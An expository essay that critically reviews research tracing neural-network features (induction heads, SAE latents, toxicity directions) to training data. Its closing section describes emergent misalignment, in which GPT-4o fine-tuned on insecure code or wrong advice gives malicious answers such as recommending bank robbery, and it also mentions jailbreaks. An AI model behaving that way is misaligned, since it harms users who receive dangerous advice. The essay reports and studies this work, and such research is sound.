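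Some concepts may also be learnable from almost any photograph. Konz and colleagues raise this possibility for the transition concept, since most photographs contain boundaries. To check that the linear classifiers weren't just detecting boundaries, they trained classifiers to tell the concept's images from images of ordinary boundaries and curves, and these were correct about 75% to 90% of the time. But if a model can learn a concept from most of the 128,000 images, removing 10,000 will have little effect, and we can't learn from the test what happens with concepts that are learnable from only a few images.

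A linear classifier's score can also stay high when the network's own feature weakens, because the classifier can combine many directions, including ones the network doesn't use for the concept. If removing the images had halved the feature's strength, the new classifier could have doubled its weights and scored just as well. Running the same test on an untrained network, or after a removal that should certainly matter, would show how large a loss the test can detect.

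### How training data affect induction heads

Chen and colleagues ran a much more thorough test on induction heads. These are attention heads, components that let each token draw information from earlier tokens, and they raise the probability of B after "A B … A". An induction head depends on a previous-token head in an earlier layer, which adds to B's internal state a record that A came just before it. When A occurs again, the induction head finds B by matching this record to A.

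They trained four models from the Pythia family, with 14 to 160 million parameters, and saved them often enough to track induction heads as they formed. To measure these heads, they generated short sequences of random tokens and appended an exact copy to each. A head's score is the average share of its attention that goes from each token in the copy to the token it should copy next. The score rises from about 0.1 early in training to 0.4 to 0.5 by the end of the formation period.

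In the smallest model, the head formed between steps 1,000 and 2,000. Chen and colleagues calculated how much each of the 1,024,000 training texts from that period influenced the head's copying, and selected the top 100,000. They again used random repeated tokens as probe inputs. In one retraining run, they blocked the gradients of the selected texts, so the model processed them without learning from them. In another, they inserted a second copy of these texts at step 900. They repeated the experiment with the other three models and with previous-token heads, generally selecting about a tenth of the texts or fewer.

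Blocking the selected texts delayed or weakened the heads during this period, and repeating them made the heads form sooner. Blocking or inserting the same number of random texts had little effect. Inserting random texts is an important control because 100,000 extra texts add nearly 100 training steps, which might have made the heads form sooner regardless of the texts' content.

Earlier research had suggested that repeated word pairs help induction heads form, so Chen and colleagues added a stricter control to the insertion experiment to test whether the influence ranking was only finding repetition. They chose the control texts without using the ranking, but matched them to the selected texts on two-token and three-token sequences, and kept their sources and entropy similar. The control texts helped less than the selected ones, so the ranking reflected something about useful texts that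 these simple statistics do not capture.

The attention score measures only which tokens a head attends to, so a further test measured how much switching the head off lowered the model's score for the correct next token. The head's contribution to the correct prediction rose over the same period as its attention score and responded to blocking and repetition in the same way. The texts had therefore affected the head's contribution to predictions as well as its attention pattern.

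The experiments show that the selected texts affect how quickly the heads develop. Chen and colleagues describe the texts as both necessary and sufficient for the heads to develop, but the results don't support that. Heads formed without the texts and ended up about as strong, so the texts were necessary only for the usual speed. Repeating the texts sped up development, but all the other data were also contributing, so this doesn't show that the texts would be enough on their own.

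Two further experiments suggest that the influential texts are largely interchangeable. The first replaced influential texts from steps 1,400 to 1,500 with ones from earlier or later in training, and texts from every period worked better than random replacements. In the second, texts selected for one induction head also affected the other induction heads, but had much less effect on heads with different functions. If the causal training examples form a set, it is a large class of texts with useful repetition.

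In the second experiment, the heads still developed with a random 95% of the texts blocked. This probably reduced the training by much less than 95%, because Pythia models train with Adam, an optimiser that divides each step by the recent size of the gradients. With most gradients blocked, the remaining ones still produce steps of roughly normal size, though noisier ones. The experiment is similar to training for a while with much smaller batches. It shows that the heads don't need any particular text, but it is weaker evidence about how much data they need in total.

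The interventions also changed how well the models used earlier context to predict later tokens. Models with stronger induction heads showed a larger improvement in their predictions over the course of a long text, which fits the idea that induction heads are responsible for this ability. But repetitive texts could also train the ability in other ways, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that hidden common causes remain possible.

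### Writing new texts that have the same effect

If repetitive structure is what makes a text useful, new texts with the same structure should work as well. Chen and colleagues took the 2,000 most influential texts for the 14-million-parameter model and had a language model, DeepSeek-V3, describe their structure as templates, ignoring what the texts were about. This produced around 900 distinct patterns. DeepSeek-V3 then wrote a small program for each pattern to generate examples of it. Adding these synthetic texts during training gave the following induction scores at the end of the formation period:

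| Pythia model | Synthetic texts added | Score without them | Score with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14M | 100,000 | 0.432 | 0.485 |
| 31M | 20,000 | 0.472 | 0.523 |
| 70M | 20,000 | 0.304 | 0.352 |
| 160M | 10,000 | 0.508 | 0.558 |

The improvements are modest but occur in all four models. The heads in other runs eventually reached similar strength, so the higher scores probably mean that the heads formed faster, not that they were permanently stronger.

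Patterns from the smallest model worked better in the 160-million-parameter model than patterns from the larger model's own influential texts, which raised the score only to 0.521. An influence calculation on a small model takes little compute and may therefore be enough to find useful data for a larger one, although this is a single comparison.

In the smallest model, synthetic texts worked better than real influential texts in amounts up to 50,000, but real texts worked better at 100,000. Chen and colleagues suggest that the synthetic texts were too repetitive at that amount because they all came from a limited number of patterns.

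The synthetic texts are useful evidence about cause because a program produces the repetition with arbitrary content, which separates structure from subject matter. We can't tell from a ranking full of LaTeX and XML whether mathematics, markup or repetition is responsible.

### What the experiments leave out

The evidence for SAE latents is much thinner. Chen and colleagues show a few highly ranked training texts for each of two latents in Pythia-70M. One is a LaTeX latent, and its texts are full of mathematical notation. The other's texts contain many line breaks. They didn't block or repeat any of these texts and retrain, so nobody knows whether the texts helped either latent to form. They also ranked texts for induction heads in language models with 1 and 7 billion parameters, again without retraining.

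Their scores also cover only direct effects on the head, not effects that pass through earlier layers. The retraining runs include both, because blocking a text stops it from changing any part of the model. A text that matters mainly through earlier layers might have a low score and so not have been chosen for blocking.

Both studies suggest that the formation of a feature or head can be spread over a great deal of data, but Chen and colleagues provide stronger evidence. Konz and colleagues found no effect, but their measure might have missed one. They also tested only finished networks, so they could not have seen whether removing images merely delayed a concept, as blocking texts delayed the induction heads. Chen and colleagues found clear effects on how quickly the heads formed, which shows that their measure could detect a change, yet the heads' final strength was about the same.

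This result may not hold for every feature. Repeated sequences and visual boundaries are common throughout the training data, and detecting them helps with many predictions. The Golden Gate Bridge latent in Claude 3 Sonnet is different because learning about the bridge doesn't help predict most texts. A feature for a person who appears in three documents could depend heavily on those three. Testing this would require repeating the retraining experiment on rare features.

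### Finding the same feature in a retrained model

A retraining test assumes that the researcher can recognise the feature in the new model. This is easy if the feature is defined by what it does. For example, a head that attends to the previous token is a previous-token head wherever it is in the network. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) reports that such heads appeared in every random seed of Pythia-14M, at roughly similar points in training.

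A direction in activation space is harder to identify again. Konz and colleagues explain why with a simple case. Suppose that two networks compute the same thing, but the internal states of the second are a rotated version of those of the first. A state x in the first becomes Ux in the second, where U is the rotation, and the concept's direction a becomes Ua. The lists of numbers for a and Ua may look completely unrelated. But rotation doesn't change the angle between two vectors or their lengths, so the projection scores are equal on every input:

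(Ua)·(Ux) = a·x

This is why they compared the linear classifiers' predictions rather than their directions. For the same reason, one can't simply apply the old SAE to a network retrained from new starting parameters. The LaTeX latent would probably respond to something else or not at all, even if the new network represented formulas well.

Starting both runs from the same parameters and using the same data order makes them easier to compare, and allowed Chen and colleagues to follow a particular head from run to run. Even with these controls, a function can move from one head to others. In the 160-million-parameter model, one intervention lowered a head's induction score by 0.26 while other heads grew stronger. A researcher who looked only at the first head would have concluded that the data change damaged the model's copying, when other heads may have taken over some of it.

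If the researcher trains a new SAE for the retrained model, there has to be a rule for deciding which new latent corresponds to the old one. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, compare three possible rules, for two SAEs trained on the same layer of the same model. Two latents could be the same if their directions are similar, if they are active on the same inputs, or if removing them changes the model's output in the same way. For the second rule, the overlap between activations h₁ and h₂ is

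ρ = E[h₁h₂] / √(E[h₁²] E[h₂²])

where E stands for the average over inputs. It is 1 if the activations are always proportional and 0 if the latents are never active together.

Suvorikova and colleagues prove that the first two rules can give opposite results. Two latents can have identical directions but never be active on the same input, or have perpendicular directions but always be active together. The third rule depends partly on the second. If the rest of the model responds linearly, the similarity of two latents' effects is ρ multiplied by the similarity of what their directions do to the output, so latents that are never active together can't count as the same under the third rule.

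Comparisons by activation and by direction often disagree because a latent has split. Suppose the old dictionary has one LaTeX latent, and the new one has four with the same direction, for formulas in papers, forum posts, textbooks and code comments. If each of the four accounts for a quarter of the squared activation, its overlap with the old latent is √(1/4), or 0.5. The old latent then has four perfect counterparts by direction but no close one by activation. Suvorikova and colleagues handle splitting by dividing each latent's activation among several counterparts so that the total dissimilarity is small. The directions they compare share one space because both SAEs describe the same model. If a model is retrained from different starting parameters, only activation patterns and effects on the output are directly comparable with the original's.

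### How often latents disappear by chance

The researcher also needs to know how often a latent disappears when the data stay the same. Paulo and Belrose matched latents one-to-one between two SAEs and counted a pair as shared if the cosine similarity was at least 0.7 for both their encoder directions and their decoder directions. (The encoder direction helps determine when a latent is active, and the decoder direction is what it adds to the reconstruction.) For Pythia-160M, two SAEs with about 33,000 latents each shared 42% of them. A randomly chosen latent therefore had a 58% chance of disappearing when only the SAE's random seed changed.

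A latent found in only one of the SAEs could still be meaningful. One such latent activated on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activations well. The latent it was paired with in the other SAE had a similarity to it of only 0.10 and activated on characters inside longer words.

Gerasimov and colleagues provide a way to estimate how often each latent would be missing by chance. They trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 with different seeds and, for each latent, counted how many of the other SAEs contained one with a similar direction. Most latents reappeared in nearly every SAE and a smaller group in almost none, with an average rate of about 75%. Suppose the LaTeX latent normally reappears 95% of the time but is missing from all five SAEs in an experiment without LaTeX. If the five runs are independent, the probability of this by chance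 is 0.05⁵, or about 3 in 10 million. If the latent normally reappears only 30% of the time, the probability is 0.7⁵, or 17%, so its absence from all five is weak evidence that removing LaTeX had an effect.

These rates come from retraining only the SAE. If the experiment also retrains the language model, latents may well reappear less often, and the baseline should come from retraining both the language model and the SAE on the full data. Gerasimov and colleagues found that latents with low reappearance rates more often respond to fragments of words, capital letters or punctuation. A latent for a single LaTeX command may therefore be a worse subject for a retraining test than one for formulas in general.

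Smaller dictionaries are more reproducible. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), the share of latents with a match across seeds was 91.8% for SAEs with 512 latents, 87.0% for 4,096 and 54.5% for 32,768. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) reports 93.3% for an SAE with 15 latents. But a dictionary that small is unlikely to have a latent for anything as specific as LaTeX. A better training method might avoid this trade-off. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) proposes one that, before each dictionary update, works out more carefully which directions each activation needs. It reports more consistent dictionaries across seeds for several language and vision models.

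Comparing individual neurons across seeds of a model doesn't require a second dictionary, but it still requires a baseline. One published measure takes a neuron's highest correlation with any neuron in another seed and subtracts its highest correlation with a set of randomly rotated neurons. By this measure, a smaller share of neurons recur in a larger GPT-2. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) points out that the random baseline may rise with model size, so the smaller share might not mean that fewer neurons recur.

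### When deleting data creates a feature

Removing training data might make a feature disappear, but it can also make a model learn a feature it didn't have before. *Do Unlearning Algorithms Learn the Right Features?* (Dolgova, Sanyal and Stich, 2026) proves that this can happen even when the deleted fraction is arbitrarily small. The paper studies machine unlearning, which tries to make a trained model behave as if it had never seen certain data.

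The proof uses a very small network with three inputs. The first input, s, is a shortcut that always reveals the correct label y, which is either 1 or −1. The other two inputs, z₁ and z₂, reveal the label only in combination, by whether they have the same sign or opposite signs. This is known as an XOR feature. In most of the data, the same sign means that y is 1. In a small fraction ε of the data, it means that y is −1, and there the values of z₁ and z₂ are larger:

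| Group | Share of the data | Shortcut s | y × z₁ × z₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | 1 − ε | c × y | ε |
| Deleted | ε | c × y | −(1 − ε) |

Here c is a positive constant. The last column shows how strongly each example supports the XOR rule. Its average over all the data is

(1 − ε)ε − ε(1 − ε) = 0

If 1% of the examples are in the second group, 99% of the data support the rule with a strength of 0.01 and 1% oppose it with a strength of 0.99, so the two groups' total effects cancel exactly.

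The network's output is

as + ½(u·z)² − ½(v·z)²

where a is a number and u and v are lists of two numbers. At the start a is zero and u equals v, so the squared terms cancel. On the full data, nothing pushes u and v apart, because the average signal for the XOR rule is zero. They stay where they are forever while a keeps growing. The trained network relies entirely on the shortcut.

Once the 1% is gone, all the remaining examples support the XOR rule, so u and v begin to separate during retraining. Training changes them in proportion to their current size, which lets them grow faster than a. Eventually the XOR feature, which the original model lacked, becomes so strong that the shortcut is negligible in comparison.

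When ε is 1%, the values of z₁ and z₂ in the deleted group are about ten times as large as in the rest of the data, so 1% of the examples can cancel the other 99%. The theorem proves that a small deletion can have this effect, but not that deleting a random 1% of web text would. Exact cancellation must be rare in practice.

The deleted examples had a large causal effect because they had prevented a feature from forming, so no feature of the original model would lead a researcher to them. An SAE trained on that model wouldn't have a latent for the XOR rule, because the model didn't represent it. A retraining test that only checks whether the old latents are still present would therefore miss the biggest change. To find it, a researcher would have to train a new SAE on the retrained model and look for latents with no counterpart in the original SAE.

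Dolgova and colleagues also looked for such changes in real image classifiers. They fine-tuned a small vision transformer on CIFAR-100, an image dataset with 100 classes, with and without 20 of the classes. Because features don't always recur across seeds, they compared groups of 20 models rather than single models. In each model, they found the directions along which the last hidden layer varied most and recorded how each direction responded to the same set of images. They treated directions from different models as the same feature if their responses were sufficiently correlated, which avoids the problem of rotated coordinates.

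Retraining without the 20 classes removed some features and added others, to a similar extent. It isn't surprising that the retrained models learned different features, because removing whole classes also changes the task. The models never have to tell those classes apart from the rest. Dolgova and colleagues also tried a narrower deletion with another classifier, ResNet-56. They removed images of sea animals with blue borders and plants with green borders, which made up 4.64% of the training images, so every class kept some examples. They tested this deletion because it targets a simple visual shortcut, and they caution that other deletions may leave a model's features essentially unchanged.

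## Changing how much of a kind of data a model sees

Induction heads seem to form from a large class of repetitive texts, none of which matters much by itself. For features like that, it makes sense to study the amount of data of a given kind instead of searching for individual texts. Researchers can check whether the features in a finished model are better developed when there was more relevant training data. They can also train several models on different mixtures of data and see how a feature changes. This takes far more computing but, unlike the first method, gives direct evidence of cause.

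### How often a fact has to appear

Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, compared relations such as the one between a country and its capital. When a model completes "The capital of France is", its internal state at "France" passes through many layers before the model predicts "Paris". The relation has a linear representation if one simple formula can stand in for those layers:

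o ≈ Ws + b

Here s is the state at the subject (France) in a middle layer, and o is the final state from which the model predicts the object (Paris). The same matrix W and vector b have to work for every country. To find them, the researchers took eight examples of the relation, computed the derivative of o with respect to s for each, and averaged the results. These derivatives are with respect to an internal state, not the parameters, so they can't show which training texts the representation came from.

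A "causality" score measures how good the formula is. The researchers use the formula in reverse to calculate how the state at "Miles Davis" must change for the model to predict that he plays the guitar instead of the trumpet. They then make that change, and the score is the share of such edits that produce the intended prediction.

They then counted how often each subject and object occurred in the same training sequence. For the OLMo models, whose training data is public, they searched about 2 trillion tokens. A relation's average count had a correlation of 0.82 with its causality score, compared with 0.66 for mentions of the subject and 0.59 for mentions of the object. The average score exceeded 0.9 once the pairs had occurred together about 1,000 times in OLMo-7B, 2,000 times in GPT-J (an older model with 6 billion parameters) and 4,000 times in OLMo-1B.

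In the OLMo models, the thresholds applied at every checkpoint. A relation that had passed the threshold after 41 billion tokens very likely already had a good linear representation, so the amount of relevant data seems to matter more than the length of training. But the counts are averages over all the pairs in a relation, and some relations below the threshold also had good representations, so seeing Paris and France together for the thousandth time need not have any special effect on a model.

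A model can also know facts without representing them linearly. When given a few examples, OLMo-7B named a star's constellation correctly 84% of the time, although each star and its constellation appeared together only about 21 times on average. The causality score for this relation was just 44%.

Merullo and colleagues also fitted a regression to estimate how often a term occurred in the training data, using the quality of the linear formula and the probability the model gives to the correct answer. For objects in relations that the regression had not seen, the estimate was within a factor of ten of the true count about 70% of the time, about 30 percentage points more than with probabilities alone. A regression fitted on OLMo-7B also worked on GPT-J, with 65% of estimates in that range, compared with 31% for always guessing the average. From GPT-J to OLMo-7B, the improvement was small, at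 49% compared with 41%.

Individual estimates can be far off. The true number of mentions of Princess Diana was 27,094, but the regression estimated 5,826 when it used Prince William as the subject and 131 when it used Prince Harry. The method could suggest that a company trained its model on a lot of text about some subject, but it can't identify the texts that formed a representation.

### Changing the frequency

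Merullo and colleagues make no causal claim, because testing one would have required pretraining the models again on different data. Countries that writers often mention with their capitals also appear in more kinds of sentence and alongside more other facts. The frequent mentions, the variety of sentences and the other facts could each help a linear representation form.

*Rewriting History* (Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues, 2025) took short stretches of pretraining in which OLMo 2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters had learned certain facts, and repeated them with different documents. It measured the models' accuracy on facts, not how they represented them. Replacing the documents that mentioned both the subject and the object of the facts lowered accuracy on them, but accuracy stayed 31 to 67 points above that of always guessing the most common answer. Moving such documents earlier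 made the model learn the facts sooner. Accuracy on other facts hardly changed.

Replacing every document that mentioned either the subject or the object stopped the learning completely. This fits the finding of Sindlinger and colleagues that many of the most influential sentences for a fact contain only one of its two names. But this intervention is much less targeted, since it replaced 17% to 44% of the documents, compared with at most 5% when both names had to occur. Replacing every document that mentions France for part of training, for example, removes other information about the country as well as the name of its capital.

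The researchers made a narrower change in an experiment on gender bias, swapping the gender of the pronouns in documents that mentioned a stereotyped profession and leaving almost everything else as it was. This reduced the models' tendency to assume that, say, a developer is a man. Because the edited documents kept their subject, source and length, those properties can't explain the result. Making similar edits that separate the names in a fact, then measuring causality scores, would directly test the thresholds of Merullo and colleagues.

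### Adding toxic text

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured how the share of a kind of data affects an internal representation. They suspected that a model trained on very little toxic text would represent toxicity along a direction it also uses for other things. If so, suppressing toxicity would damage the model's other abilities.

They first tested the idea in a tiny transformer that had to represent 12 features in a space with only four dimensions. They defined a feature's entanglement as its highest absolute cosine similarity with any other feature:

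entanglement of feature i = max |vᵢ·vⱼ| over all j other than i

where each v is a direction of length 1. With 12 directions in four dimensions, the average can't be below 0.43, and in practice it was about 0.8 for features with plenty of data. Features with little data were more entangled, and adding data for them brought them close to the others.

The researchers then trained versions of Olmo-1B on about 20 billion tokens of filtered web text, adding posts from the forum 4chan in steps from 0% to 25%. They tested how well the models represented toxicity by training a linear classifier on the activations of each attention head. Average accuracy was only about 1 percentage point higher with 25% 4chan text than with none. The larger difference was in how many heads let a classifier detect toxicity especially well.

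Those heads matter for steering, in which a researcher pushes a model's activations along a direction while it writes. Steering the 30 best heads away from toxicity gave these results on one set of prompts:

| Model and steering | Toxicity of output (0–100) | Loss on ordinary text |
|---|---|---|
| No 4chan, no steering | 41.4 | 2.60 |
| No 4chan, strong steering | 19.8 | 2.88 |
| 10% 4chan, no steering | 49.5 | 2.62 |
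| 10% 4chan, weak steering | 16.3 | 2.65 |
| 10% 4chan, strong steering | 2.6 | 3.23 |

Weakly steering the model trained on data with 10% 4chan text made its output less toxic than strongly steering the clean model did, and harmed its predictions less. Above 10%, steering became less effective but still worked better than in the clean model.

The improvement in steering is good evidence that the added posts changed something useful inside the model, but weaker evidence that they reduced entanglement, which Li and colleagues measured only in the tiny transformer. A classifier can become more accurate without the direction becoming more separate from others. Steering also worked on the model trained without 4chan text, so that model had learned some representation of toxicity from the filtered web text.

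The toxicity of the 4chan posts may not be the only cause, since they are also informal, argumentative and full of slang. Li and colleagues kept the amount of clean text constant, which rules out a loss of clean data as the explanation, so the models with more 4chan text also trained for longer. Adding the same amount of text from a politer forum would help separate these effects. The same control would be useful for alignment pretraining, which adds texts about well-behaved AI systems.

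### Working backwards from a structure to the data

In these experiments, the researchers chose a kind of data and then looked at its effect. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, start from a desired change inside the model and calculate how to change the data. Let μ be a list of internal measurements and h a list of the weights given to different data. For a small change in the weights,

dμ = χ dh

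Each entry of the matrix χ is a susceptibility, which is the response of one internal measurement to slightly more weight on one piece or kind of data. The name comes from physics, where it describes, for example, how strongly a material becomes magnetised in a magnetic field. To find the data change that produces a desired internal change, one inverts the relationship:

dh = χ⁺ dμ_target

where χ⁺ is the pseudoinverse of χ. If several data changes would work, this formula picks the smallest.

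It helps to consider several kinds of data together. Suppose that adding a unit of LaTeX raises measurement A by 2 and doesn't change B, while adding a unit of code raises both by 1. Raising B by 1 without changing A then requires adding a unit of code and removing half a unit of LaTeX. Ranking the data by their effect on B wouldn't reveal the need to remove LaTeX, because LaTeX has no effect on B.

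The internal measurements aren't activations. For an attention head, Wang and Murfet keep the rest of the model fixed, let the head's weights vary randomly near their trained values, and record how much the loss rises. The head's susceptibility to a token is

χ = −Cov(rise in average loss, token's loss − average loss)

where the covariance is over the random variations. This gives a score for every token, much as an influence function would. A further calculation, the singular value decomposition, then finds patterns of tokens that affect the heads in similar ways.

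Wang and Murfet tested this on a language model with 3 million parameters and 16 attention heads. One of the patterns consisted largely of tokens that continue a repeated sequence, and it was linked to the model's induction heads. They retrained the model, multiplying the loss on the strongest of these tokens by 0, 1, 2 or 4, with four seeds for each weight. With a weight of 0, induction heads almost entirely failed to form. With weights of 2 and 4, they formed earlier and became stronger, and models with a weight of 4 often had three of them instead of the usual one or two.

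When Chen and colleagues blocked up to 10% of the training texts, induction heads formed later but still formed. The difference makes sense if the heads need repetition in general but not any particular repetitive text. However, the models and training runs also differ, and none of the four settings ignored an equal number of random tokens.

The next experiment trained small transformers to tell whether brackets were correctly nested. The training data left out sequences like "))((", which have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but in the wrong order. A model could therefore get every training example right either by checking the nesting or by just counting each kind of bracket. Its answers on the left-out sequences show which rule it learned, because only a model that checks nesting gets them right.

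The measurement here was the local learning coefficient, which describes how tightly the loss constrains the weights around a solution. In the theory behind patterning, when two solutions fit the data equally well, training favours the one with the lower coefficient. Wang and Murfet found that sequences like "(()())))", which would be correct without the last two brackets, raised the coefficient of the nesting rule but barely changed the coefficient of the counting rule. They replaced about 18% of the training set with such sequences and retrained 100 models. Average accuracy on the left-out sequences fell from 0.310 to 0.004, so nearly every model had learned to count.

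They also tried to push models towards nesting by adding slightly unbalanced sequences in which closing brackets outnumbered opening brackets for most of the length. Accuracy rose to 0.497, but not for the expected reason. The new data should have raised the counting rule's coefficient, but it lowered both coefficients, and lowered the one for nesting more. Wang and Murfet suggest that the change in the data may have been too large for a formula that assumes tiny changes. The formula helped find useful data here, but it isn't a reliable way to explain why the data worked.

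Two simpler experiments chose the data without using susceptibilities. When Wang and Murfet plot tokens so that those with similar susceptibilities are close together, spaces form a "fin", ordered by how many spaces come before them. After they shortened every run of spaces in the training data to a single space, the fin lost its shape. When they instead replaced half of the closing braces with runs of up to 50 braces, a new fin appeared for braces. However, they made that plot using the altered text, so it would help to check whether the original model also produces a fin on the same text.

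Patterning currently takes a lot of computation. Scoring enough tokens for the induction experiment took about 500 times as much computation as training the model. None of the experiments used an SAE latent's activation as the internal measurement, so it is unknown how well the method would work for a latent like the LaTeX one.

### When features appear

Researchers can also follow features through training. One could train a new SAE at each checkpoint and match the latents, but *Learning to Read Out* points out that this is error-prone, because SAEs with different seeds learn partly different latents. Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, avoid the problem with a crosscoder, which learns one dictionary for all the checkpoints. If x(t) is the model's state at checkpoint t, then

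x(t) ≈ b(t) + f₁d₁(t) + f₂d₂(t) + …

Each feature has a single activation f on a given token, calculated from all the checkpoints together, but its direction d(t) can change from one checkpoint t to another. If the feature doesn't exist yet at a checkpoint, training shrinks d(t) almost to zero there. The length of d(t) therefore measures how developed the feature is at checkpoint t.

Ge and colleagues applied this to 32 checkpoints of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B. Some features were present in the randomly initialized network and gradually faded. Most of the others began to form around step 1,000. By then the models had largely learned how often single tokens and pairs of tokens occur, which explains how the loss could fall quickly before many features had formed. More complex features tended to peak later, but the correlation was moderate (0.31 for 100 features), and the complexity ratings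 came from a language model that judged top-activating examples.

In the larger model, features that respond to the previous token appeared between about steps 1,000 and 5,000, and most induction features appeared between 10,000 and 100,000. Chen and colleagues saw an induction head form by step 2,000 in a much smaller Pythia model, so the timing depends on the model and on what one measures.

Knowing when a feature appeared helps narrow the search for the data that caused it. Texts that the model saw only afterwards can't have started the feature, and texts from just before are good candidates for influence scores or retraining. The order in which features appear can also suggest what a feature depends on, as with previous-token and induction features. But timing alone doesn't identify the data, since if the texts come in random order, LaTeX is about as common at step 900 as at step 1,100.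 When thousands of unrelated features begin to form at about the same step, the cause is more likely a change in the model than particular texts. Data can also keep shaping a feature for a long time. In *Crosscoding Through Time*, grammatical features kept becoming more abstract after the models' accuracy had stopped improving.

Timing is much more informative when researchers also change the data. Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, trained models with 163 million parameters on ordinary text mixed with sentences that compare, for example, the areas of two countries. When asked which of two countries is larger, the models at first tended to name the one mentioned more often in the training data. Later they favoured one position in the question, either the first country or the last. Models trained on enough comparison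 sentences eventually learned to answer correctly.

When these sentences made up 0.01% of the data or less, the models never learned the task. At 0.1% they began to learn it after about 2,500 steps, and at 1% within 1,000. The early preference for frequently mentioned countries was the same in every case. It became much weaker only when the researchers selected ordinary text that mentioned all countries about equally often. They inferred these strategies from the models' answers and didn't look for the features behind them. They acknowledge that selecting text this way also changes its subject matter, with less about American politics and more about small countries.

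### Data on which the feature is inactive

Experiments that vary the mixture of training data can reveal effects of texts unrelated to a feature. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, mixed invented biographies with ordinary web text. A model with 70 million parameters memorised almost nothing from 320,000 biographies when they made up 25% of the data or less, but began to learn them at shares above 30%. Longer training barely helped, and at a share of 20% the model still recalled almost nothing after seeing each biography about 3,000 times.

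Gu and colleagues explain this by competition for the model's limited capacity. Suppose that using a little more capacity for biographies would lower the loss on them by b, and using it for web text would lower the loss there by w. If biographies make up a share r of the data, they are worth learning only when

rb > (1 − r)w

that is, when r > w/(b + w). Below this point, the model does better by using all its capacity on web text, however often it sees the biographies. A larger model has already learned more of what web text can teach it, so w is smaller and the threshold is lower.

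So removing web text could help a model learn the biographies. Raising their share from 20% to 40% without adding any would require removing 62.5% of the web text. The removed text doesn't mention the invented people, so a feature specific to one of those people would be inactive on this text, and a list of the feature's top-activating examples would leave it out. An influence function could give the removed documents non-zero scores, but each score estimates the effect of a tiny change in a document's weight, and that effect is almost zero well below the threshold. Even removing some of the biographies can help, because the model then sees each of the others more often. Gu and colleagues found in one experiment that this made the model memorise more people in total.

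The frequency thresholds that Merullo and colleagues found therefore probably don't hold for every model. A thousand joint mentions might be enough in one training mixture but too few in another, where more of the other data competes for the model's capacity. However, the two studies measured different things, and facts about capitals are unlikely to behave exactly like invented biographies.

The same competition makes experiments with mixtures hard to interpret. If a researcher doubles the share of LaTeX and a feature grows stronger, the cause could be the additional LaTeX or the loss of whatever it replaced. Li and colleagues avoided this by keeping the other data constant, but that lengthens training. Running the experiment several times, with LaTeX replacing code in one run and news articles in another, would show how much the choice of what to replace matters. Finding out whether the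 formulas, the backslashes or the surrounding academic prose are responsible would still take narrower edits, like the swapped pronouns.

Results from small models may also be misleading about larger ones. Gu and colleagues warn that a small model can be below the threshold for learning from a kind of data, even when a larger model would learn a lot from it. An experiment on a model with 70 million parameters could therefore show that a small share of LaTeX makes no difference to a feature, even if the same share would produce that feature in a model a hundred times the size.

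## Tracing the misaligned-persona feature to its data

A latent in OpenAI's GPT-4o provides a good test of whether the texts that activate a feature reveal where it came from. In 2025, OpenAI researchers found that the latent helps control emergent misalignment and activates on quotations from characters such as war criminals and fictional villains. Nobody has tested whether GPT-4o learned the feature from such quotations.

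### From bad car advice to bank robbery

Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment in 2025 when they fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with programming. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues got the same effect with wrong advice. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 user requests in each of eight domains, including health, law and car maintenance, along with correct and incorrect answers. Fine-tuning on the incorrect answers made models broadly misaligned, unlike fine-tuning on the correct ones. GPT-4o fine-tuned on wrong car advice suggested a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme when asked for quick ways to make money.

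Advice about cars doesn't mention bank robbery, so the researchers looked for something inside the model that could connect the two. They trained an SAE with 2.1 million latents on the middle layer of the GPT-4o base model, using documents from its pretraining data. They then ran the original and fine-tuned models on 44 prompts that might elicit misaligned answers, and calculated for each latent

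rise = average activation after fine-tuning − average activation before

They also steered the original model along the directions of the 1,000 latents that had risen most, one at a time, because a latent can rise a lot without affecting behaviour. For the most promising latents, they used the greatest steering strength that kept incoherent answers to 10% or less. The latent that produced the most misalignment, which they named "toxic persona", was number 10 in the ranking. Several of the other effective latents were related to sarcasm.

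Steering in the opposite direction reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. It almost eliminated misalignment in the model trained on insecure code but not in the one trained on bad legal advice, according to OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), a summary for a wider audience that calls the latent "misaligned persona".

Wang and colleagues also tested why fine-tuning would strengthen this latent. Steering the original model towards it lowered the loss on all the datasets of incorrect advice and raised the loss on almost all the datasets of correct advice. Gradient descent can therefore make bad car advice more probable by strengthening the latent, and the stronger latent then also affects answers about money. This is good evidence about fine-tuning, which started when the model already had the feature.

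### What OpenAI tested and what it assumed

The steering experiments support the claim that the latent affects behaviour, though pushing a model hard along any direction might make it misbehave. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) tested this possibility for similar features in three open models. Each model was steered with 50 features drawn at random from those that fine-tuning had strengthened most. The highest rate of misaligned answers a random feature produced while the model stayed coherent was 0.2% or less on average, compared with 2% to 5% for features chosen because their descriptions seemed relevant.

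Wang and colleagues separately claim, based on the latent's top-activating examples, that it responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. In one example, two German servicemen laugh about attacking civilians during the Second World War. In another, a character in Harry Potter fan fiction plots to trap Harry into marriage. A third, a news report about awards for sexist remarks, doesn't quite fit the pattern. In a collection of chatbot conversations, the latent was most active on offensive passages and on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training.

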